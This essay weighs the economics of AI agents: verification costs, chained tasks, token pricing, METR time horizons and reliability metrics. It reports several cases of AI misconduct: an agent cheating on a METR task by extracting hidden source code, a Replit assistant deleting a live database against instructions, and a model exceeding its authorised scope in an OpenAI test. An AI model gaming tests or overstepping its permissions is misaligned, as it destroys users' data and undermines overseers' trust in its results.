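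In the example, the agent costs $4 and an employee working alone costs $60, so by that rule the shop should already have automated the job with the 80% agent. But if an error costs $500, the agent's cost rises to $104 per statement. Having the employee do the whole job by hand would then be cheaper, at $70 with a 2% error rate.

This objection is fair when the rule is used as business advice, but weaker against the original model, which is about wages and employment across an economy. An economist could also keep the rule by including errors and review in the machine's cost. Separating those costs from the cost of computing becomes more important as computing gets cheaper. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the cost of automation to keep falling, but not the cost of verification.

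A harder problem for the task-by-task approach is that checking one task can depend on the others. Liebau gives the example of an agent that books a complicated trip in which each booking is correct by itself, but the flight lands after the last train has left. He argues that the cost of checking therefore grows with the number of possible combinations, and that agents are worth using only for jobs in a middle range. Very small jobs aren't worth the payment fees, and jobs with many interdependent parts cost more to check than a person would charge to do them.

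A traveller doesn't have to check all 45 pairs among ten bookings, because they can read the itinerary in order and see whether each connection works. A person who booked the trip by hand would also have to check that everything fitted together, so not all of this checking is due to the agent. Liebau's argument is stronger for work such as a large program, where a change in one place can break something far away.

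### Chains of tasks

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) examines a different connection between tasks. It uses the O-ring model of production, in which the quality of the result is the product of the quality of every step, so one bad step spoils good work elsewhere. If each of a job's ten steps is done to 95% of the ideal standard, the result is only about 60% of the ideal.

In one model of automation, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so automating one step frees time to do the others better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can take more care over strategy. Automating one step therefore changes the value of automating the next, so a firm may do best to automate several steps at once or none. An hour of review can also cost more than an hour's wages, because a lawyer who spends the freed time checking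 the agent's document review has less time for strategy.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) examines work in which an AI does several neighbouring steps and a person checks only the last. The check takes the same time however many steps come before it. Adding a step makes failure more likely, but handing that step to a person would mean stopping to check the AI's work first. If a check takes time *t* and the AI completes the steps with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the expected time is *t* divided by the product of those probabilities, because the AI keeps trying until it succeeds.

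They give an example with three steps, here in minutes:

| Step | Time for a person | Time to check the AI once | AI's chance of success | Expected time with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and the AI the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. But if the AI does all three and a person checks only the final result, the expected time is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The AI does the second step even though it usually fails at it, because this arrangement spares a person the slow first step and the separate checks.

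The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that are easy for the AI and two that are hard. If they alternate, it's quickest for a person to do all four, which takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, the AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. A business that rearranges its work may gain from an agent that would not have saved time before.

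These results rest on two generous assumptions. One is that each attempt costs only the person's time, as under a flat subscription. Demirer and colleagues say that adding a running cost wouldn't change the forces at work, but it can change which arrangement is cheaper. The three-step chain succeeds only about 26% of the time, so it needs almost four attempts on average. If running the AI cost the equivalent of 1.9 minutes of wages per step on each attempt, the chain would lose all its advantage over treating the steps separately.

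They also assume that the person catches every failure. If the person instead catches 90% of failures and the AI tries again after each rejection, about 22% of the accepted results would be wrong, compared with about 1% if the AI did only the third step. The chain saves about 20 minutes per job, which isn't worth it if an error wastes several hours. Long chains therefore need either a very reliable agent or a check that catches almost every failure, such as good automatic tests.

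Chains can also reduce handovers. When one worker passes a job to another, somebody has to explain what has been done and what remains, which is especially time-consuming partway through a task. Demirer and colleagues use the example of a professor who wipes the board during a lecture. A cleaner would do it for less, but calling one in would take longer than wiping it. An agent that handles a run of steps can remove some of these handovers. It can also shorten the remaining ones by summarising the work, which would let firms divide jobs more finely. The model doesn't predict which effect will be larger.

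Some evidence suggests that people already use AI in this way. Demirer and colleagues combined lists of the tasks in 872 occupations with records of what people did with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Tasks done with AI tended to come in runs, which averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than in randomly shuffled versions of the data. A task was also about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the one next to it was, even after allowing for differences between types of occupation or work. In a separate set of 525 business processes, those whose AI-suitable steps were more scattered used AI for fewer of them. The occupation data showed no clear effect of this kind.

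The evidence is indirect, because neighbouring tasks may resemble each other and a language model supplied the task order in the occupation data. Even at face value, an average run of 1.45 tasks means that most runs contained a single task. This suggests that people were still checking or taking over after nearly every step, and had not yet made most of the savings that the economic model predicts from longer chains.

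## What it costs to run an agent

In the worked example above, an agent checks a supplier's statement for an assumed $4. That cost is realistic for a job that takes a large model about 60 steps, and little of it is spent on writing the answer.

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and a task statement, and works for 60 steps. At each step it writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning, which the software then discards, and 500 tokens of notes and tool requests. The tools return another 1,500 tokens. The record grows by 2,000 tokens a step and reaches 138,000 by the last step. The model reads the whole record at every step, so it reads 4.74 million tokens in all, although only 138,000 of them are new.

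Re-reading the same text at the full input price would be very expensive, so providers store, or "cache", text they have already processed. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and 20 cents per million to read it back, compared with $4 for ordinary input. Providers bill reasoning as output, which costs $20 per million tokens for Opus 5.5.

| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
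|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading stored text | 4,602,000 | $0.20 | $0.92 |
| Processing and storing new text | 138,000 | $5.00 | $0.69 |
| Reasoning | 90,000 | $20.00 | $1.80 |
| Notes and tool requests | 30,000 | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Total | | | $4.01 |

The agent's run costs $4.01 with caching and would cost $21.36 without it. A single call to the small Claude Haiku 5.5, which reads the statement once and writes 2,000 tokens matching its lines to orders, costs 0.3 cents. The agent costs about 1,300 times as much as that call, but only as much as six minutes of an employee's time. The employee's full 90 minutes cost $60.

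The cost of re-reading grows faster than the number of steps, because the agent re-reads its record at every step and the record keeps getting longer. If the agent needs 120 steps instead of 60, reasoning and notes cost twice as much, re-reading costs 3.6 times as much, and the total rises to $9.37.

### What the measurements show

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the programming agents Claude Code and Codex for their own work. In the median step, the model re-read about 119,000 stored tokens, read 875 new ones and wrote 214. At list prices, re-reading made up 59.5% of the cost and output 11.2%.

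*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found nearly the opposite in its programming tests, where output made up 51.1% of the cost. The two results are consistent because output was 2.7% of the tokens in those tests but only about 0.3% in the developers' sessions, where the agent had much longer records to re-read. A business with short jobs should therefore look first at how much its agent reasons and writes, while one with long sessions may save more by starting a new session for each task.

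Cutting the text an agent reads can make it more expensive to run. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38% of the text returned by tools raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again. The paper also cites a roughly 2.5-fold difference in the cost of finishing the same feature with the same model but different harnesses (the software around the model).

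Human supervision adds a small computing cost. If an employee takes more than five minutes to answer the statement agent's question near the end of the job, the stored text expires and the shop pays 69 cents to process it again instead of 3 cents to read it. Zhu and colleagues found that most such losses came while the agent was waiting for its user. But the extra 66 cents is about one minute of the employee's wages, so the employee's time remains the larger expense.

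Model calls can make up nearly all of the cost of running an agent, or only a minor part of it. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an agent that searched for promising porous materials in an 80-minute session. The model calls cost $11.44 and were nearly the whole expense, because the scientific calculations took under five minutes of computing. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, set agents to speed up the training of a small language model. In most attempts, 70–90% of the money went on running the experiments.

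### Failed and parallel attempts

An agent that gets 80% of statements right at $4 each costs $5 per correct statement if failures cost the same as successes, but failures often cost more. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real programming problems. The models generally used more tokens on the problems that all of them failed than on those that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi-K2. This is probably because the models can't reliably detect a task they can't solve, so they keep opening and editing the same files.

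Spending more on a given problem didn't reliably help either. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. This is a reason to stop an expensive run early and give the job to a person, although a spending limit will also cut off a few runs that would have succeeded.

Running several agents at once also multiplies the cost. *Insights Generator* (2026), a study of tools that diagnose agents' failures, reports that one analysis averaged $5.13 with a single programming agent and $38.09 with a team of subagents, which also took more than twice as long. Extra agents are worth paying for only if their results are better, or if a cheap test can pick out the best of several attempts.

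### Ord's estimate of hourly cost

If agents handle longer tasks each year only because their users spend more on computing, a longer time horizon may not make them better value. The philosopher Toby Ord investigated this possibility in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He took the cost of a task at an agent's 50% time horizon and divided it by the hours a human expert would need. If an agent costs $20 to run on a task that would take an expert two hours, it costs $10 an hour by this measure, however long the agent runs.

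METR published a chart of the time horizon that several agents reached at different levels of spending. Each curve rose steeply at first and then flattened. Ord found the point on each curve where the agent did an hour's worth of human work for the least money. That minimum ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 an hour for human engineers.

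The advantage shrank as the agents approached their limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve began to flatten. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as the engineer, and failed half the time.

Ord concluded there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but he acknowledged its weaknesses. The chart covered few models, some curves turned up oddly at the end, and METR seemed to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of an older one. He also compared cost with time horizon rather than release date, so he did not directly measure a trend over time. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he called the result weak evidence of a noisy trend.

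His method probably also overstates the cost of an ordinary task. A higher spending limit lets an agent finish a few very long tasks, which lengthens its measured horizon, but the agent doesn't spend the full limit on every task. Dividing the limit by the horizon therefore prices typical tasks more like the hardest ones. The models are also out of date, so the $350 figure is no guide to what an agent costs in late 2026.

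Later evidence supports part of his argument. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The benchmarks' questions stayed the same, so anyone who always bought the best model paid more each year for the same work. But the newer models could also do longer tasks, so the hourly cost at the time horizon may not have risen.

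METR's experiment on training a small language model compares agents with people more directly. From interviews with two experienced contributors, METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, to make training 1% faster. It then compared what hiring people and running agents would achieve on the same budget. The older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement at any budget. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better than people on budgets up to somewhere in the low thousands of dollars, and worse on larger ones.

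On this task, newer agents had become more competitive with people, the opposite of what Ord feared. But the curves still flattened as he described, and a buyer who kept spending on the agent would eventually have done better to hire someone. This result covers only one task and relies on a rough estimate of human costs, so it can't establish the general trend.

### Falling prices and rising bills

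Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. In a note on measuring models' abilities, METR (2026) separates the score an agent can reach with no spending limit from the spending it needs to reach a fixed score. Ord was interested in the score, since he followed each year's best agents towards their limits. A business with a set task, such as checking statements, cares more about the spending needed to reach a fixed score.

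By that measure costs have fallen quickly. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million output tokens to get 27% of them right. By December a newer model needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs in general fall by a factor of five to ten each year. Gundlach and colleagues reached the same range from their larger set of prices.

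At the slower of those rates, a job that costs $350 today would cost $70 in a year and $14 in two. Epoch AI warns that the decline may slow, and that it may partly reflect small models that do well on benchmarks but are more brittle in other work. Epoch AI's earlier *AI inference price trends* estimated declines of 9 to 900 times a year, but in its 2026 article Epoch AI considers that estimate less than ideal evidence, partly because it doesn't account for reasoning models.

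List prices show a less clear trend because suppliers keep adding expensive models at the top of their ranges. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and now charges $4 for Opus 5.5. Its most capable general model costs $8, down from $10 for the previous version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. OpenAI has raised prices at the top of its range. It charged $5 for GPT-5.5, according to its *API Pricing* page, and charges $10 for the successor, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* page. The statement job would cost about $12.30 on Astra if it used the same number of tokens.

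Price lists are a poor way to compare the costs of models, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5.

A shop can also use a cheap model for the routine parts of an agent's job. Suppose the statement agent needs the quantities from 40 delivery notes of 5,000 tokens each. Haiku 5.5 can extract them all for under 3 cents, if it writes 300 tokens per note. Opus 5.5 would cost $1 just to process and store the notes, and more whenever it re-read them. But if an undetected error costs $500, one extra error by Haiku in every 500 statements would cancel the $1 saving.

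Total spending can rise even as all these unit prices fall, partly because an agent uses far more tokens than the chatbot it replaces. Bai and colleagues found that a programming task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical conversation about code. Even if the price per token fell tenfold, the agent would still cost over a hundred times as much as the conversation.

Lower prices also make more jobs worth doing. If a check cost $40, the shop might run it only on its ten largest suppliers' statements, for $400 a month. At $4 it might check all 200, and its bill would double to $800. The extra spending is worthwhile if the added checks find enough mistakes, but a finance department that budgeted for a 90% saving would exceed its budget.

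### Unpredictable bills and runaway sessions

The average session in Zhu and colleagues' data cost $9.70, but the median cost 61 cents. A manager who budgeted from a typical session in a trial would have underestimated spending by a factor of about 16. The most expensive 1% of sessions, about 43 of them, cost at least $178 each and made up at least 18% of all spending. Many of these may have been long, useful projects rather than failures. Most of the developers were working on research software, so costs may be distributed differently in other businesses.

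Some of the variation in cost is due to chance. When Bai and colleagues gave a model the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Human judgements of difficulty predicted token use only weakly. Nearly 7% of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour.

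The agents were not much better at forecasting their own costs. Their predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with their actual token use and were consistently too low. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* predicted the cost of a new task from four others, with a median error of 161%. A business that runs thousands of similar jobs can still budget from its own average, but one that runs a few large jobs has little basis for an estimate.

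The worst bills come from loops that nobody stops. A program might retry a failed request all weekend, at a few cents each time, and run up thousands of dollars before anyone checks. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed overruns of this general kind from 2023 to 2026, across 21 software projects. Because Khan searched specifically for overruns, the catalogue can't be used to estimate how likely one is, but it shows that independent developers keep making the same mistake. A further 28 entries, in which maintainers acknowledged a missing budget control, suggest the simple remedy of a hard limit on the total cost of a run. A limit on the number of steps is less dependable, because late steps can cost much more than early ones.

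### Who pays for a failed attempt

When a supplier charges by the token, the customer pays for every attempt, including failures. Apart from the risk of losing the customer, the supplier has little direct reason to make its agent end unsuccessful attempts sooner. Bai and colleagues still expect pricing by the token to remain the most practical arrangement until suppliers can predict costs better.

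A flat fee per employee, or "seat", moves the risk of heavy use to the supplier. This works for chatbots because most people use a modest and predictable amount. With agents, one customer's long sessions can cost more than the fees from many customers, so the supplier has to charge light users more, limit usage or take the loss. Bhati says programming tools are already moving from predictable seat licences to variable charges. Variable charges also give programmers a reason to hesitate before asking for another attempt, which a flat fee does not.

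Some suppliers charge by the case. eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) advertises the company's customer-support service from $299 a month for 500 tickets or chats (about 60 cents each), with model costs included. The supplier bears the cost of a long conversation, but the buyer pays whether or not the customer's problem gets solved. If the agent solves 80% of cases, the buyer pays about 75 cents for each one solved, plus an employee's time on the rest.

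Charging only for resolved cases would put the computing cost of failure on the supplier. If each attempt costs 16 cents, as in the refund example, a supplier that resolves 80% of cases has to charge at least 20 cents per resolved case to cover this cost, and one that resolves 40% has to charge at least 40 cents. Suppliers would gain from making their agents more reliable, but also from counting doubtful cases as resolved. If an agent refuses a valid refund claim and the customer gives up, a supplier that counts silence as success would bill the shop for the case. Waiving a 20-cent fee would also do little to compensate a shop whose agent pays a $60 refund by mistake.

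## How often agents fail, and how badly

The worked examples above are based on assumed accuracy rates of 80% and 98% for an agent handling supplier statements. The best-known measure of what agents actually achieve is the time horizon, introduced by Kwa and colleagues at METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as possible. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.

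An agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. According to METR's account of its statistics, the agent's chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*. The parameter β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of *h* and β that best match the agent's passes and fails. It can then calculate the horizon for any success rate. For example, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

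The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also warns against reading the figures as a forecast for ordinary jobs, because the tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. The people who set the times had no background in the project, so a "two-hour task" is closer to two hours of a new employee's time than an experienced one's. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

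### The latest measurements

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model (2025–26) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 0.17 |
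| GPT-5.2 (December) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 (March) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 0.18 |

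A model with a shorter 50% horizon can be the better choice. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the intervals are too wide to be sure of the order.

METR reports the Mythos Preview result only as at least 16 hours because it considers higher measurements unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In its January 2026 update to the suite, METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

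Cheating complicated a newer measurement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. If cheating counts as failure, the 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards those attempts, the horizon is 71 hours, and if it counts them as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. The lowest is the most relevant for a business, because a result that passes the test without doing the job is an undetected error. According to Metavert, METR had published no horizon for any later leading model as of October.

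The small number of long tasks also makes the results easy to distort. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, and the suite then had only 14 tasks of that length. Their topics were public, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. METR has since enlarged the suite, but a few tasks still affect the results a great deal. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it did very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects that the scores reflect a real strength.

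The upward trend is clearer than any single figure. The longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On METR's enlarged suite, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute that a person would need for the task. A two-hour task then has twice as many minutes in which the agent could fail as a one-hour task, and the agent has to get through all of them to succeed.

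If the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of length *h*, it has a 25% chance of completing two such tasks in a row, and a 12.5% chance of completing three. In general:

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord calls *h* the agent's half-life. To find the longest task it can do with a given chance of success, we solve for *t*:

*t* = *h* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5)

This gives a task length of 0.32*h* for 80% success, about *h*/7 for 90%, and about *h*/70 for 99%. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides that length by about ten.

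Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of getting one day's work right has only a 25% chance of getting two days' work right. The model also suggests that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes, since otherwise an early error wouldn't make the whole task fail. In METR's data, people's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. People succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would predict about 0.4%. This could be because people are better at correcting themselves, though Ord notes that it could also come from pooling people of different ability.

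Ord compared his curve with METR's data for six agents and judged, without a statistical test, that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve while using one adjustable parameter instead of two. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.25. Ord's curve predicts 0.32, which he considered close enough given the noise.

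The model fits the newer agents less well. For Opus 4.6, it predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, which is more than three times the 70 minutes in METR's data and above the top of the interval. All six agents in the table have ratios below 0.32.

Part of the gap may come from the curve METR fits to its data. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve flattens to fit those failures, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours. Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so the change closes only part of the gap.

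A likely reason for the rest, which Ord anticipated, is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 3 hours on one kind of task and 48 hours on another, and gets equal numbers of each. Its overall 50% horizon is about 9 hours and its 80% horizon about 2, very close to the adjusted figures for Opus 4.6. An agent could therefore be equally likely to fail in every minute of a particular task, even though the model's predictions are wrong for a mixture of tasks. A business that multiplies a published 50% horizon by 0.32 can't assume that the agent will get four out of five tasks of that length right.

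### Work that needs 99% success

The two curves for Opus 4.6 agree at 12 hours, where both give 50%, but they give very different answers for short tasks:

| Time the task takes a person | Success rate with a constant chance of failure | Success rate on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 93% |
| 90 minutes | 92% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 40% |

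An employee takes ten minutes to handle the cracked kettle refund from scratch. Dropping approval would save money only if the agent got more than about 99.3% of refunds right. If refunds were as hard for the agent as METR's tasks, its success rate would be just below that threshold on Ord's curve and far below it on METR's. Checking a supplier's statement takes an employee 90 minutes. For that task, at the earlier costs, an autonomous agent would be cheaper than a supervised one if an undetected error cost less than about $194 on Ord's curve, or $109 on METR's.

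The gap is even wider for the 99% horizon, which is about ten minutes on Ord's curve and 19 seconds on METR's. Both figures are extrapolations, and the 19-second figure is probably too low because of how METR's curve handles failures on easy tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. If the marking program wrongly rejected good work in 1% of attempts, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

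A shop would have to check about 300 of its agent's statements, and find no errors, to be 95% confident that the agent's error rate was below 1%.

Agents may eventually reach this standard on longer work. Assuming that horizons double every seven months, Ord estimated that agents would do tasks of a given length with 99% success about four years after they first did them with 50% success. With METR's more recent doubling time of 131 days, his model gives a little over two years. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 gives about four years even with that faster doubling. These estimates assume that the curve keeps its shape as agents improve, which may not be true.

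### Why trying again often doesn't help

An agent's attempts at the same task aren't independent. If they were, an agent with a 50% chance of success would succeed at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time, and almost always in ten. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

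Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks. Its overall success rate is then 50%. Allowing three attempts per task raises this only to 62.5%, and more attempts can't raise it above 67%. Each failure also makes it more likely that the task is one the agent can't do. After one failure, the second attempt has a one-in-six chance of success, and after two, the third has a one-in-ten chance.

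This changes when a business should stop retrying. In the supplier example, each attempt costs $4 to run and $10 to review, while an employee can do the job for $60. If attempts were independent, a retry would have a 50% chance of avoiding that $60, so it would save $30 on average and cost $14. With a one-in-six chance, it saves only $10 on average, so the shop should give the statement to the employee after the first failure. The model of chained steps by Demirer and colleagues, in which the AI keeps trying until it succeeds, is too optimistic for the same reason.

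GPT-5's results come from only a few runs per task, so it might have succeeded on the twentieth attempt at some tasks it always failed. A retry is also more likely to succeed if something changes, such as when a reviewer explains what was wrong. Retrying also works well for temporary faults, such as an order system that fails to respond.

Failing repeatedly on the same tasks has one advantage. If a shop can work out which statements the agent always gets wrong, it can send those to an employee and let the agent do the rest. If the failures are random, the shop has to check every statement.

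### Reliability beyond the success rate

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure this difference. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve metrics. Here they are applied to the refund agent:

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | What the shop would learn |
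|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used | Whether identical claims get the same decision, by similar steps and at a similar cost |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded requests | Whether the agent copes when the order system times out or a customer phrases a request oddly |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Whether the agent's stated confidence helps to identify bad refunds |
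| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of harm | How often the agent breaks the shop's rules, and how much damage results |

To measure how consistent outcomes were, they ran each task five times, calculated (2*p* − 1)² from the success rate *p*, and averaged the results across tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. GPT-5's pattern of thirds would score about 0.67, while an agent that succeeds half the time on every task would score 0, although both have an overall success rate of 50%.

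The predictability metrics use the agent's rating of its own confidence, from 0 to 100, after it finishes a task. An agent is well calibrated if it's right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether it gives higher ratings to its successes than to its failures. An agent that gets 70% of refunds right and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which refunds to check. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination.

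Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They repeated each task, and also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time.

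Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded.

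The website AI Productivity published overall scores from an earlier version of the study. They ranged from 78.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 85.2% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 84.6%. Each score is an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, so 85% doesn't mean the agent gets 85% of tasks right. The scores are only a rough guide, because Rabanser and colleagues later corrected a mistake in how they calculated the consistency of outcomes.

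The results on confidence matter most for the cost of review. Reviewing only the unusual supplier statements was cheaper than reviewing all or none of them, assuming the shop could tell which ones were risky. Calibration has improved in recent models, but on τ-bench most models' confidence ratings were almost no help in identifying which tasks they had got right. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than chance. A shop would do better to choose cases for review by the amount of money involved or how unusual they are than by the model's confidence.

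The finding that reliability lagged behind accuracy should be treated with some caution. Scores for coping with tool faults and changed formats were already close to their maximum, so an average that includes them can't rise much. Rabanser and colleagues also tested only two benchmarks, one with very few tasks, and used a single software setup for each, so other setups might give different results. Regardless of the average, the inconsistent outcomes and weak confidence ratings are problems for anyone who wants to remove the reviewer.

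### Why severity matters as well as frequency

In 2025, an AI assistant made by Replit, a company that offers online programming tools, deleted a database of live data against its instructions. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case to show that an average success rate leaves out how serious each failure is. Deleting a database and putting a file in the wrong folder each count as one failed task, although the misplaced file takes only seconds to fix.

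Rare disasters can account for most of the average loss, and a trial is unlikely to reveal them. If an agent destroys data worth $100,000 in one task in 10,000, this adds $10 to the average cost of a task. But a trial of 500 tasks has about a 95% chance of containing no such disaster.

Rabanser and colleagues measure safety by multiplying the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. They keep this score out of the overall average so that good results elsewhere can't make up for poor safety. But their severity scale runs only from 0.25 for low to 1 for high, so an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. A deleted database could easily cost a business thousands of times as much as a minor slip, rather than four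 times, so a business should use its own dollar estimates instead.

They argue that their tests could have warned of the Replit failure, for example by checking whether the agent still obeyed a ban on deletion when the instructions were reworded. This is plausible, but they reached this conclusion after the failure and did not run the tests on Replit's agent.

A more dependable precaution is to limit what the agent can do. An account without permission to delete data would have blocked the command even though the agent ignored the instruction not to delete the database. Backups that the agent can't reach would reduce the loss if it found another way to delete the data. Both measures reduce the loss per undetected error, though they don't improve the agent's success rate, and they cost much less than having a person watch every command.

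The refund agent can't do its job without permission to pay, so it needs a different kind of limit. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds. The shop could cap each payment at the price of the order, which would prevent the largest overpayments but not refunds to people who weren't entitled to them.

### What newer models have changed

The newest models Rabanser and colleagues tested broke far fewer rules on τ-bench than older ones, and serious violations were rare. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest further progress. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether an agent facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

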